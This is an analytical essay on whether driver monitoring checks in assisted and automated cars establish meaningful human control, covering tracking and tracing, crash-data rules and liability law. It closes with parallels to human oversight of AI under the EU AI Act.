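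IIHS (2024) summarises the most extensive work, on BMW and Nissan cars. Nissan Rogues with assisted driving had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. Rogues with automatic braking and adaptive cruise control but no lane centring had 54% fewer. The apparent benefit of assistance was just as large on slower roads, where drivers probably rarely used it. Better headlights on the better-equipped cars may explain part of the difference. The crash records did not show whether the assistance was on or what the monitor had detected. IIHS found little evidence of a safety benefit from assisted driving.

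Super Cruise would be a more informative case because it combines a face camera with escalating alerts. LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues (2023) analysed data from thousands of cars in everyday use and found that hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions. But hard braking is only a proxy for crash risk, and a driver who fails to notice a hazard also does not brake hard. Two of the seven researchers worked for General Motors.

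Insurance data have the same problem of bundled features. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that larger packages of safety features on Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 brought larger benefits. GoAuto reports that the most comprehensive package combined a driver attention alert with pedestrian detection, lane departure prevention and several other features.

A better study would compare cars that have the same assistance but different monitoring, and record how many miles each drives with assistance on. Manufacturers could do this by sending a monitoring update to a randomly chosen half of their cars a few months before the rest. Fatal crashes would probably be too rare to show a difference, but less severe collisions might be common enough.

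### When a target stops being informative

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. A statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control behaviour. Hand contact is probably an example. Under a hands-on rule, drivers hold the wheel partly to avoid warnings, which would explain the earlier finding that contact is weak evidence of supervision.

In the invented example, the reading stops being informative when drivers pass equally often whether or not they are supervising. As drivers learn to pass without supervising, both alarms and passes become less informative. Before drivers adapted, an alarm raised the probability that the driver was not supervising from 10% to 47%. If they learn to pass 90% of the time when not supervising, an alarm raises that probability only to 18%.

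How easily a driver can satisfy the monitor without supervising depends mainly on how much of the work of supervising the measured behaviour requires. A driver can hold the wheel while looking at and thinking about something else. Group C in the Volvo study kept at least one hand on the wheel about 98% of the time but was distracted a third of the time. Looking at the road is harder to separate from supervising. A driver who looks up only to end a warning may still be thinking about something else, but has a chance of seeing a stopped lorry.

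A reading is also more likely to stay informative if drivers have no reason to produce it. For example, if a car responds to distraction by making automatic braking start earlier, rather than by giving a warning, drivers have no warning to end by looking attentive. They could still come to rely on the extra protection and look away more.

Manufacturers can also encourage involvement without warnings. Some systems stay on when the driver makes small steering adjustments. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of cars with such systems were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These are survey answers, and the owners may differ in other ways, but the approach gives drivers a driving-related reason to hold the wheel.

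## Tracking: whether the car responds to human reasons

Even if every driver who satisfied the monitor really was supervising, the car might still pull the wheel back as the driver steered around a cyclist. The tracking condition covers such failures because it concerns what the car and driver do together.

### Acting for the right reason

Tracking, as Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven define it, requires a decision-making system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The amount of hardware and software between a person and the outcome does not matter. The system includes the people who operate the machine and, in driving, the road, the signs and the traffic rules.

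The definition draws on two older theories. The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action only if the process that produced it would have responded to strong reasons to do otherwise. A person with agoraphobia may recognise strong reasons to go out and help someone in the street but stay indoors because of the phobia. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven apply the same test to a person and a machine together.

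The tracking condition draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief must vary with the facts to count as knowledge. Suppose a viewer sees Federer serving for the match in what seems to be this year's Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Even if Federer goes on to win this year, the viewer did not know it, because they would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

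Machines can be right by luck in a similar way. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error by checking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A car that stops at pedestrian crossings only because the vehicle ahead stops has the same defect. It would stop correctly in dense traffic but fail the first time it had to stop with no vehicle ahead.

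A system that tracks human reasons must detect the relevant facts and change its behaviour when those facts give people a reason to want something different. It doesn't have to be infallible, but how reliable it must be depends on its purpose, and Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven don't set a figure.

### The scale from intentions to values

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange reasons on a scale by how directly they influence a system's behaviour. They start from a traffic psychology model that divides driving into operating the controls, choosing manoeuvres and planning the trip. They add norms and values to these levels, which brings in people outside the car. The table applies the scale to a car coming up behind a cyclist.

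| Kind of reason | Example | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | Steer away from the cyclist now | Driver |
| Manoeuvre | Overtake smoothly | Driver |
| Plan | Get home safely | Driver |
| Norm | Leave cyclists enough room | Lawmakers, other road users |
| Value | Protect life | Society |

Reasons further down the table are usually more complex and more distant in time from the behaviour they explain. They take effect through the simpler ones. For example, a plan to go home leads to a series of turns and lane changes. A person can also have a plan without any of the immediate intentions. Bus passengers, for example, plan to get to work but don't decide when the driver brakes.

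Reasons can conflict, so a car also needs a rule for choosing between them. As an illustration, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that the car follow the most immediate reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In their first example, Lucy is driving herself home in thick fog, and the car swerves around a wreck she has not seen. It overrides her intention to go straight on because that conflicts with her plan to get home safely. In the second, John sees the same wreck and doesn't feel like stopping. His car disables the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue outranks his plan. Many people would find John's car intolerable, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that a different rule could give drivers more freedom.

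### Whose reasons count

The definition requires only that the reasons belong to humans, whether the driver or designers, programmers or legislators. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven expect automated cars to comply with all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, though possibly not with one driver's peculiar interpretation of them.

They also hold that a system can be under meaningful human control while serving a bad purpose. They regard the tracking condition as satisfied if a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war and the weapon does what the commander wants. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system must instead track normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count for or against an action.

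The disagreement affects ordinary driving. If a driver sets an assisted car to travel 30 km/h over the limit and it does so, the car tracks the driver's intention but not the law or the interests of people nearby. Engineers cannot determine by measurement alone whether that car meets the condition, because someone must first decide which reasons take priority.

### Why a passed check does not measure tracking

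The argument has three premises:

1. Tracking is a property of how the whole system would respond across a range of situations.
2. A driver monitoring check reads the state of one component, the driver, at one moment.
3. The driver's state and the system's responses can vary independently.

A passed check therefore does not measure tracking. The third premise is necessary because a reading from one part can sometimes measure the whole. For example, a drop of blood from a finger gives a good measure of the sugar in the bloodstream because blood circulates. A check on the driver would likewise measure tracking if the system responded well whenever the driver was attentive and badly whenever the driver was not.

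The first premise follows fairly directly from the definition, which concerns what the system would have done if the reasons had been different. Philosophers also apply the condition to single events, such as crashes, but this doesn't undermine the premise. A single failure can show that a system does not track some reason in some circumstances. A success is very weak evidence of tracking, as the classifier's correct answers demonstrate.

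The second premise is slightly too strong. Regulation 157 lets a system use signs of availability from the previous 30 seconds, and Euro NCAP's test for short distraction adds up glances over 30 seconds. More accurately, the check covers the driver's state over a short, recent period. It still does not measure tracking, because even a complete record of the driver's gaze on a trip would not show what the car would have done if a child had stepped out.

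Approval tests examine the car's responses, including whether it stops if the driver is unresponsive. They are better evidence of tracking than a check during a drive, but they are evidence about the car's design. Passing that check adds only that the monitor classed the driver as attentive or available at that time.

### An attentive driver and an inattentive one

Two invented cases support the third premise. In the first, a driver using steering assistance on a country road is holding the wheel and watching a cyclist. The cyclist swings out to avoid a drain, and the driver steers to leave more room. The assistance treats this as drifting out of the lane and pushes back. The driver overrides it, but half a second late and with less room than intended. The driver passes every check on hands and eyes throughout, yet the car has worked against the driver's immediate intention, the rule about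 leaving room and the cyclist's interest in not being hit.

The car in the cyclist case failed at tracking because it resisted its driver over a lane marking, when nobody had a good reason to stay that close to the cyclist. Resistance alone is not a tracking failure, since Lucy's car also overrode its driver, but in response to a wreck that gave her a strong reason to swerve. A monitor pointed at the driver's face would give the same reading in both cars.

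In the second case, a driver is reading a message in their lap as the car approaches a crossing. It detects a pedestrian about to step out, slows early and stops with room to spare. It would have done the same in rain, at night or without another vehicle ahead. The driver fails the monitoring check, but the car's behaviour fits the pedestrian's interests, the traffic rules and the driver's plan to arrive safely.

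The second case is less clear if it involves an assisted car. Lawmakers have a reason for requiring drivers to supervise, and this driver is ignoring it, so the system as a whole still fails to track one relevant reason. It may also fail to respond at the next crossing if the car can't recognise the hazard there. The case shows only that a driver can fail the check while the system responds well to most of the relevant reasons.

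Some experimental evidence supports the claim that the car's design matters separately from the driver's state. George and colleagues had 24 people each use two kinds of steering automation, both of which sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one version, the driver and the car applied force to the wheel together. In the other, the car gave up the steering once the driver pushed hard enough, then gradually took it back. Drivers reacted sooner with the shared version, and the minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist was about a third of a standard deviation longer. All participants knew they had to watch for failures. The sample was small and young, and George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary.

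### When the driver supplies the responsiveness

Defenders of monitoring can object that, in assisted driving, the driver is the part of the system that understands reasons. An assisted car may not respond correctly when a police officer waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road, but an engaged driver knows what to do. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio themselves similarly argue that the limits of artificial intelligence need not prevent tracking, because the people in the system can respond to reasons. On this view, evidence that the driver is engaged is good evidence that the system tracks reasons.

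The objection is right that supervision is close to a precondition of tracking at this level, because an assisted car without a supervising driver loses most of its ability to respond to unusual situations. But it also assumes that the check detects engagement, that the engaged driver acts in time and that the car lets the action take effect. In the Gothenburg experiments, nearly all of the drivers who had to avoid the object were watching the road, but more than a quarter of them hit it. In those runs, car and driver together failed to respond to an obvious reason to steer or brake, although a gaze check would have passed almost everyone.

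Engaged drivers do not always act on good reasons. For example, an attentive driver can speed past a school. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, report preliminary results in which drivers' intentions did not necessarily match their behaviour. They ask why an automated system should have to meet a condition that human drivers do not meet.

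A passed driver monitoring check is evidence of one important contribution to tracking. It is stronger evidence in a car that yields smoothly to the driver than in one that resists. Because its strength depends on the rest of the system in this way, a pass does not measure tracking itself.

### When the car responds to inattention

A second objection is that monitoring can be part of tracking as well as a way to report on the driver. If a car brakes earlier because its driver is looking away, or stops because its driver has passed out, it responds to a fact that gives everyone on the road a reason to want the car to behave differently.

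Mecacci and Santoni de Sio analyse a 2016 crash in which a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so in a narrow sense it was responsive to him. But he wanted both to leave the driving to the car and to arrive safely, and these reasons conflicted. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio identify two ways in which the car failed to respond to his wish to arrive safely. It did not detect the lorry, and earlier it had not recognised that he was in no position to intervene, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane. Good driver monitoring would have addressed the failure to recognise his state.

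The objection refutes the claim that monitoring has nothing to do with tracking. It doesn't show that a passed check measures tracking, because in these examples the car responds to a failed one. A pass may even reduce the car's support, since some cars make their lane warnings less sensitive when they classify the driver as attentive.

The car's response also has to depend on the right property. In the Philadelphia crash, Ford's monitor probably classified a look at a phone as a look at the road. This resembles the classifier's mistake about the husky in the snow. Drivers who face the road are usually paying attention to it, but the monitor relied on the direction of the face in a case where the driver was not.

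Testers can check this part of tracking by keeping the traffic the same and changing only the driver's state. Euro NCAP does something similar when it awards points to cars that warn or brake earlier for a distracted driver. A good result shows that the car responds to inattention, but not that it gives cyclists enough room or yields when the driver steers.

### When the driver's immediate reasons drop out

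A Level 3 driver watching a film has no intentions about when to brake or change lanes, and the car is supposed to manage without them. Monitoring therefore seems to protect only the handover. If so, the argument that monitoring does not measure tracking is correct but rather pointless, because nobody should have expected it to.

A driver watching a film is in much the same position as a passenger on a bus. Both plan to arrive safely but have no view about the next turn. The car itself has to respond to that plan, the traffic rules and the interests of other road users. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control, provided it makes the system more responsive to the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven argue that changing the road can have the same effect. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still satisfy the tracking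 condition if separate lanes keep it away from them.

But the driver's immediate reasons can still affect what the car does. Under Regulation 157, a driver who looks up and sees a hazard can override the system. Monitoring mainly protects the handover, but it also serves the driver's interest in getting help when no handover is due, because the car eventually stops if the driver falls ill and no longer shows signs of availability.

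The argument still matters because people may take "the driver was available" to mean that the car was under human control. During automated driving, the driver's availability is almost no evidence of how the car behaves around people outside it. The driver of a Level 3 car could pass every availability check for an hour while the car followed other vehicles too closely.

### How the Delft researchers made tracking assessable

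Philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology have tried to turn the tracking condition into something a designer can examine. They use the scale of reasons to list whose reasons matter and how each reason could influence the car. *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) breaks the driving system into core components, mainly of the vehicle and the driver. The later synthesis by Santoni de Sio and colleagues also includes infrastructure and environment.

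*A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving* (Calvert and Mecacci, 2020) took the next step of connecting the components, by describing mathematically some of the links between human reasons and the car's behaviour. It applies these descriptions to a highly automated car that gradually learns how to overtake a cyclist on an urban road. The car has to balance traffic safety against arriving on time, so one can examine how its behaviour changes as those reasons change. This is much closer to what the tracking condition requires than measuring the driver's gaze.

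The method is still limited because, according to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, researchers have studied many of the links too little to write general equations for them without assumptions. Other links, such as the influence of society's values on what counts as an acceptable risk, remain purely conceptual. The cyclist example shows that the calculation is possible, but not that any car on sale tracks reasons well.

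Driver state is one of several groups of inputs in this scheme. The Delft researchers treat the driver's competence as necessary for meaningful human control, and compare what drivers can do with what the automation demands of them. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) found a critical mismatch between the two, especially around Level 3. A monitor could supply current values for some driver components, but their effect on the outcome would still depend on the vehicle, the road and the surrounding traffic.

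Evidence about the driver components is thin. The team had planned a large simulator study of how personality affects takeovers, but because of the pandemic it ran two studies with one participant each, both of them researchers on the project.

Another approach is to ask drivers. *Meaningful human control* (2021) proposes properties that designers can use to put tracking and tracing into practice, and George and colleagues based their questionnaire on these. Drivers felt better understood when there was less conflict at the wheel, even though the car's settings were fixed and did not adapt to them. Drivers who reacted later to a failure also tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A driver's impression of being in control can therefore be as misleading as a camera's reading of attention.

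Researchers have also begun to examine the software that makes driving decisions. *CARE Drive* (2026) presents a framework for evaluating how vision language models, which process images and text together, respond to reasons in automated driving. Such a test doesn't need to include a driver, because the tracking condition applies even when no human is operating the car.

For cars that still rely on a driver, testing the driver or the car alone is not enough. Drawing on a workshop with 11 experts from research, industry and government, Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025) argue in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* that much of the tracking condition depends on the vehicle's design, its fallbacks and the options for remote intervention. They conclude that regulators can no longer certify drivers and vehicles separately. Euro NCAP already makes points for driver monitoring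 depend partly on how the car reacts to steering, but it tests monitoring and the steering reaction separately. Neither test shows whether a driver who notices a cyclist late, in a car that has been steering for an hour, can still give that cyclist enough room.

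## Tracing: whether the monitored driver can be held responsible

The tracing condition, the second part of meaningful human control, concerns whether anyone can fairly be held responsible if that driver hits the cyclist. It requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Being in a position to understand both is enough, so failing to read a clear and accurate manual does not excuse a driver.

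Suppose a car's engineers know that its camera often misses stationary lorries but assume that dealing with them is the driver's job. The driver accepts that job but believes the car brakes for lorries. Neither the engineers nor the driver satisfies the condition, because each has only half of the required understanding. The person who satisfies it does not have to be the driver. If the head of engineering knew that the camera often missed stationary lorries and accepted responsibility for releasing the car anyway, a collision would trace back to them.

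Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to steer safely at the moment of a crash but is still responsible for it because they chose to drink before driving. A driver who turns on steering assistance after a night without sleep is in a similar position. If someone had secretly drugged the driver, responsibility for the crash would trace back to that person instead.

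### Causal, legal and moral responsibility

A driver is causally responsible for a crash if something they did or failed to do contributed to it, whether or not they were at fault. Someone who has an unforeseeable stroke and lets go of the wheel has only this kind of responsibility. Legal responsibility depends on rules about who is punished or pays compensation, and some of these rules apply without fault. In Germany, for example, a car's keeper is generally liable for injuries the car causes, even if somebody else was driving it carefully. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, which requires that the person could have known better and had a fair chance to act differently.

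The tracing condition concerns moral responsibility. Regulation 171 leaves responsibility with the driver, but UNECE notes that the regulation does not set requirements for drivers, so national law has to. Neither the regulation nor national law can make a driver morally responsible simply by naming them as the responsible party.

Monitoring can strengthen the case for blaming a driver. A warning reminds drivers that supervising is their job and, if it comes early enough, gives them a chance to respond. The car may also store the event, so investigators don't have to rely on the driver's memory.

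A driver does not learn what to watch for from a warning to watch the road, and could receive many such warnings without knowing that the car fails to detect stationary lorries. The monitor also does not establish whether the driver had a fair chance to act, because it measures how long the driver has looked away but not how long the hazard has been visible.

### What the car has to record

United Nations Regulation 157 requires every car with an automated lane keeping system to carry a data storage system that can establish how the driver and the lane keeping system interacted. It must record events including each activation and deactivation, transition demand, minimum risk manoeuvre, detected collision and severe failure. The entry for a transition demand gives the reason, such as an unavailable driver, an empty seat or an unfastened belt. The car must also record when it weakens or suppresses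 the driver's input, which could help a driver who tried to steer away and failed.

Each entry includes the date and the time in whole seconds, accurate to within one second. The data must survive a severe impact, remain retrievable if the main power fails and be protected against tampering. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. National law governs access to the data.

The list does not include passed availability checks, where the driver was looking or the warning that comes before a transition demand. Investigators would have to infer that the driver was available from the lack of an unavailability entry. This inference is weak because the regulation permits up to 45 seconds between the driver's last sign of availability and the transition demand. If a car crashes at 14:00:50 with no such entry, the driver may have been unconscious since shortly after 14:00:05.

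Whole-second entries also make it hard to judge how quickly a driver reacted. If the record shows a transition demand at 14:00:00 and the driver's steering at 14:00:03, the true gap could be anywhere between two and four seconds, even with a perfect clock.

Manufacturers can store more data than the minimum. In the BlueCruise crashes, which involved assisted driving, investigators could see how Ford's system had classified each driver in the final seconds before the crash.

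Regulation 171's monitoring rules cover what manufacturers report and contain no comparable list of events for each car to store. A manufacturer must notify the approval authority of any collision it learns of that set off an airbag or left someone needing medical help, if assistance was on at the time or in the previous five seconds. It must then investigate whether the system played a part. At least once a year, it must also report totals, such as the distance driven with assistance active and the number of times a car responded to an unavailable driver. The required totals do not include the number of hands-on or eyes-on requests. These reports can help an authority find a dangerous design, but would be of little use to a court judging one driver.

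### What ignored warnings and passed checks prove

A log of ignored warnings is fairly strong evidence against a driver if the driver was conscious and the warnings were justified. It shows that the car issued the warnings and, if they lasted 15 seconds, that the driver had time to look up. But a driver who faints leaves the same log, and an attentive driver may too if the sensor fails to detect their hands, which was a common error in the Tesla study described earlier.

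The driver's response to earlier warnings can be more revealing. A driver who ended nine warnings by nudging the wheel and then ignored the tenth almost certainly knew what the warning meant, but may still not have known what the car could fail to detect.

A log of passed checks proves that the driver met the monitor's criteria at those times. After a collision with a lorry, the driver can use the log to argue that they did everything the system required. The manufacturer can use it to reply that a driver who was watching the road must have seen the lorry and should have braked. The log does not settle the dispute, because it does not record what the driver noticed, what they expected the car to do or how much time they had to react.

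### The driver's duties in German and British law

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to cover automated driving in which a human must be able to take over. Whoever switches the system on remains the legal driver, even while not steering. The driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. They must take over without culpable delay if the system asks them to, or if they realise, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

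A German driver can therefore be at fault even if the car never issued a transition demand. Several other motorists sounding their horns at the car, for instance, might count as an obvious circumstance. A driver watching a film in noise-cancelling headphones could pass Regulation 157's availability check but miss the horns, and so arguably breach the duty to remain ready to perceive. When someone claims compensation from the driver, the law presumes the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, which makes stored data valuable to both sides. The Act requires the car to store the time and its position when control passes between driver and system, when the system asks the driver to take over and when a technical fault occurs.

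Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* relieves the driver of more responsibility. A user-in-charge is someone who is in the vehicle and in position to control it but is not doing so, because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. They generally commit no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the relevant part of the Act, sets out the limits of the user-in-charge's immunity. The immunity covers the use of signals and lights, for example, but not the driver's condition or qualifications, so it would not excuse someone for being drunk or unlicensed.

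The immunity ends when the car has issued a valid transition demand and the transition period has run out, but it can still protect a driver who has just taken over. Suppose the car approaches a queue too fast, hands over control and leaves the driver unable to stop. The driver commits no offence if the collision results from what the car did beforehand and not also from their own driving falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver. Applying this test comes close to judging whether the driver had a fair chance, and a record of their gaze could show only part of that.

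39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that each authorisation must specify how the feature is switched on and off and where it can drive itself safely. This information could help drivers understand the system's limits if they receive it in a usable form.

Neither country's rules give the driver of an assisted car this kind of relief, because that driver has not handed over the driving.

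The British scheme was still incomplete in 2026. The section defining a user-in-charge was not in force when the Act passed. *Regulating the future* (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026) reports that a call for evidence in December 2025 asked for views on users-in-charge and transition demands. On 17 June, Lightwood (2026) announced a consultation on safety principles, open until 9 September, in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The consultation document, *Automated Vehicles*, does not cover the safety of handing control back to the user, which it leaves to other rules, and it promises a separate consultation on the details of authorisation. Drivers in Britain therefore could not yet rely on the immunity in June.

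Allchorne and colleagues noted that month that the government had also not listed any vehicle under a 2018 law that created an insurance framework for self-driving cars. Makers of cars approved under Regulation 157 can apply to have them listed. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* requires these makers to explain how to download the stored data and how long the car keeps it.

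### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame often falls on people who had limited control over what happened. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early explanations stressed the operators' mistakes. A light in the control room had misled them about a valve that was stuck open, because it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

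Assisted driving fits this pattern fairly well. The manufacturer decides what the car can detect and when it warns the driver, while the driver is legally responsible for noticing whatever the car misses. Regulators do sometimes examine more than the driver's conduct, as they did before the Autopilot recall.

The public seems inclined to blame the driver. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one version of a story in which a partially automated car suddenly asks its driver to take over, the driver fails to do so and the car crashes. Depending on the version, the driver was paying full attention, had chosen to do something else or had let their mind wander.

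Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash. But a lower rating of the driver's ability made no detectable difference to how much they blamed the driver, and did not lead them to shift blame to the car or its manufacturer. On a 100-point scale, they rated the blame for the car and the manufacturer roughly 55 to 65 points lower than for the driver. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to read the news. They blamed the fully attentive driver less than the distracted drivers, but more than the car or the manufacturer.

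These results do not prove that the blame was unfair. Participants rated causal, legal and moral responsibility together, so a high score could partly mean that the driver was legally in charge. Of the 250 people recruited, 201 rarely or never drove such cars, and Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants how hard it is to supervise automation.

Many participants argued that the driver had chosen to use the car and should have known what it required. This resembles the argument about the drunk driver, but it is weaker here. Most people know how alcohol affects their driving, while far fewer may know how half an hour of nearly faultless automation affects their readiness to act.

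The best reply to Elish is that monitoring makes the driver's duty clear and enforceable. "Stay attentive" is otherwise a vague instruction that a manufacturer can cite after any crash. Monitored drivers find out within seconds that they have fallen short, so someone who ignores several justified warnings has little basis for claiming that the rules were unclear. Records can also protect drivers. Under Regulation 157, they could show that the car never issued a transition demand or that it suppressed the driver's steering.

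This reply is convincing when a driver ignored warnings, but much less so when the driver did everything the monitor required and never received a signal that anything was wrong. Monitoring could even make the crumple zone worse if a car stores detailed data on the driver's eyes but little on what its own sensors detected.

### Interviews with Tesla drivers

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, looked for evidence of tracing in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. They analysed 99 of the interviews, excluding four conducted in German. They chose the driver as the accountable human because Tesla assigns drivers that role, and based their criteria on Tesla's instructions to stay alert, keep both hands on the wheel, be ready to intervene and remain responsible.

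| What drivers said | Number who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| They kept both hands on the wheel | 39 |
| They kept one hand on the wheel | 13 |
| Their use of their hands depended on the system | 16 |
| Their alertness depended on the system | 26 |
| Their readiness to intervene depended on the system | 28 |
| They accepted control and responsibility | 19 |

Drivers generally said they were more alert and readier to intervene with Full Self-Driving Beta than with Autopilot, which they found more relaxing. One driver rested their hands under the wheel on quiet highways and jiggled the wheel when the car prompted them. Suryana and colleagues conclude that drivers knew their duties and accepted responsibility, but that their behaviour varied.

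Drivers can also mean different things when they accept responsibility. One said a crash would be their own fault, not Tesla's. Another expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot, which shows awareness of legal responsibility but not necessarily moral responsibility.

The 80 drivers not counted as accepting responsibility did not necessarily reject it. But Suryana and colleagues kept only themes that at least five drivers mentioned, so up to four could have rejected responsibility without appearing in the table. The sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts, because recruitment began in online Tesla groups and Tesla selected users of the Beta system partly by their safety scores.

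A more basic problem is that the criterion for "knowledge" covers Tesla's rules about alertness and hand position, but not the situations the car cannot handle. A driver could meet it while believing the car brakes for every obstacle. Some drivers did describe specific failures, such as the car braking for no reason or not reacting to debris. One driver, whose display kept restarting and sounding collision warnings, thought an uninformed user would not have known what to do.

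The contrast between the two systems fits a proposition in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Similarly, George and colleagues describe earlier research in which people's sense of controlling events declined as automation increased. If the proposition is right, manufacturers have to choose between keeping drivers feeling responsible and letting them relax, which is much of the appeal of assisted driving. But drivers' sense of responsibility may not match their actual responsibility, since a nervous driver may accept blame for a crash they could not have prevented and a relaxed driver may not feel the blame they deserve.

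### A driver who passes every check and still crashes

Suppose an assisted car hits a stationary lorry on a motorway. The driver had both hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and the car issued no warning. The Gothenburg experiments suggest that drivers who look attentive can crash this way. The table gives three invented versions, all with the same monitoring record.

| What the driver knew | Time available to act | Who seems morally responsible |
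|---|---|---|
| Training had explained that the car misses stationary lorries | 8 seconds | Mainly the driver |
| The manual was vague, and the car had stopped for stationary cars many times | 8 seconds | Partly the driver, but largely the manufacturer |
| Training had explained that the car misses stationary lorries | 1 second | Not the driver, unless an earlier choice was at fault |

The driver's moral responsibility differs across the three versions even though the record is the same, so an investigator cannot tell from the record alone whether the driver deserves blame. The investigator would also need to know what the driver had learned about the car and when the lorry came into view.

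Legal responsibility could follow a different pattern. If the driver had eight seconds to respond, a court would probably find them at fault whatever the manual said, because an ordinary driver must brake for a lorry in plain view. If the driver had one second, a prosecutor might argue that they had been going too fast for the conditions. That argument would trace the crash to an earlier choice, and the monitoring record has no bearing on that choice.

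Even the first version is not clear-cut. When more than a quarter of trained people fail at a task, as in Gothenburg, its designers may be asking too much of them. But most of the trained drivers there succeeded, so the task was possible, and the driver still seems to deserve some blame.

In the second version, responsibility should trace to whoever at the manufacturer knew about the lorries and approved the vague manual. The tracing condition fails if the driver did not understand the limitation and nobody at the manufacturer understood both the limitation and their responsibility for it, though a court could still hold the driver liable.

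## What driver monitoring suggests for human oversight of AI systems

A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications may rely on an employee to catch the AI's mistakes, much as an assisted car relies on its driver. The bank then needs some sign that the employee is really checking, but the easiest signs to collect are much like a hand on the wheel, which doesn't prove that the driver is paying attention.

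### Counterparts of a hand on the wheel

If a bank names a reviewer for each decision, it knows that somebody has the job, just as a seat sensor shows that somebody is in the driver's seat. A logged approval also shows that the reviewer clicked a button. The reviewer may have checked the decision carefully, or may have only wanted to clear the prompt, as some drivers tug the wheel only to end a warning.

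The time a reviewer spends on a page is more like a gaze reading. Nobody can read a 40-page file in six seconds, so the bank can safely reject an approval that arrives that fast. But a reviewer who keeps the file open for 20 minutes may have spent 18 of them on the phone. Once the bank starts rejecting fast approvals, reviewers can also learn to leave the page open longer.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk. The table applies them to the loan reviewer.

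| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How it could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that changes the outcome | The bank ignores objections |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and what would reduce it | The screen shows only a score |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | The work is so dull that attention drifts |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | A bonus rewards quick approvals |

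Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so their account overlaps with the tracing condition. A reviewer could meet none of the four conditions and still produce a complete log of approvals.

### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces,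 two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. According to Sterz and colleagues, it is especially likely when a system works well, because people have good reason to turn to other tasks. Drivers stop supervising a car whose driver assistance works well for much the same reason. Seeing the output first can also distort judgment. A judge who has seen a "high risk" score for a defendant may notice mainly the evidence that fits it. One remedy is to have reviewers form their own view before seeing the score, though this takes longer.

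Article 14 requires only that overseers be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, and awareness may not help much. In the Gothenburg experiments, more than a quarter of the drivers trained on the car's limits still hit the object.

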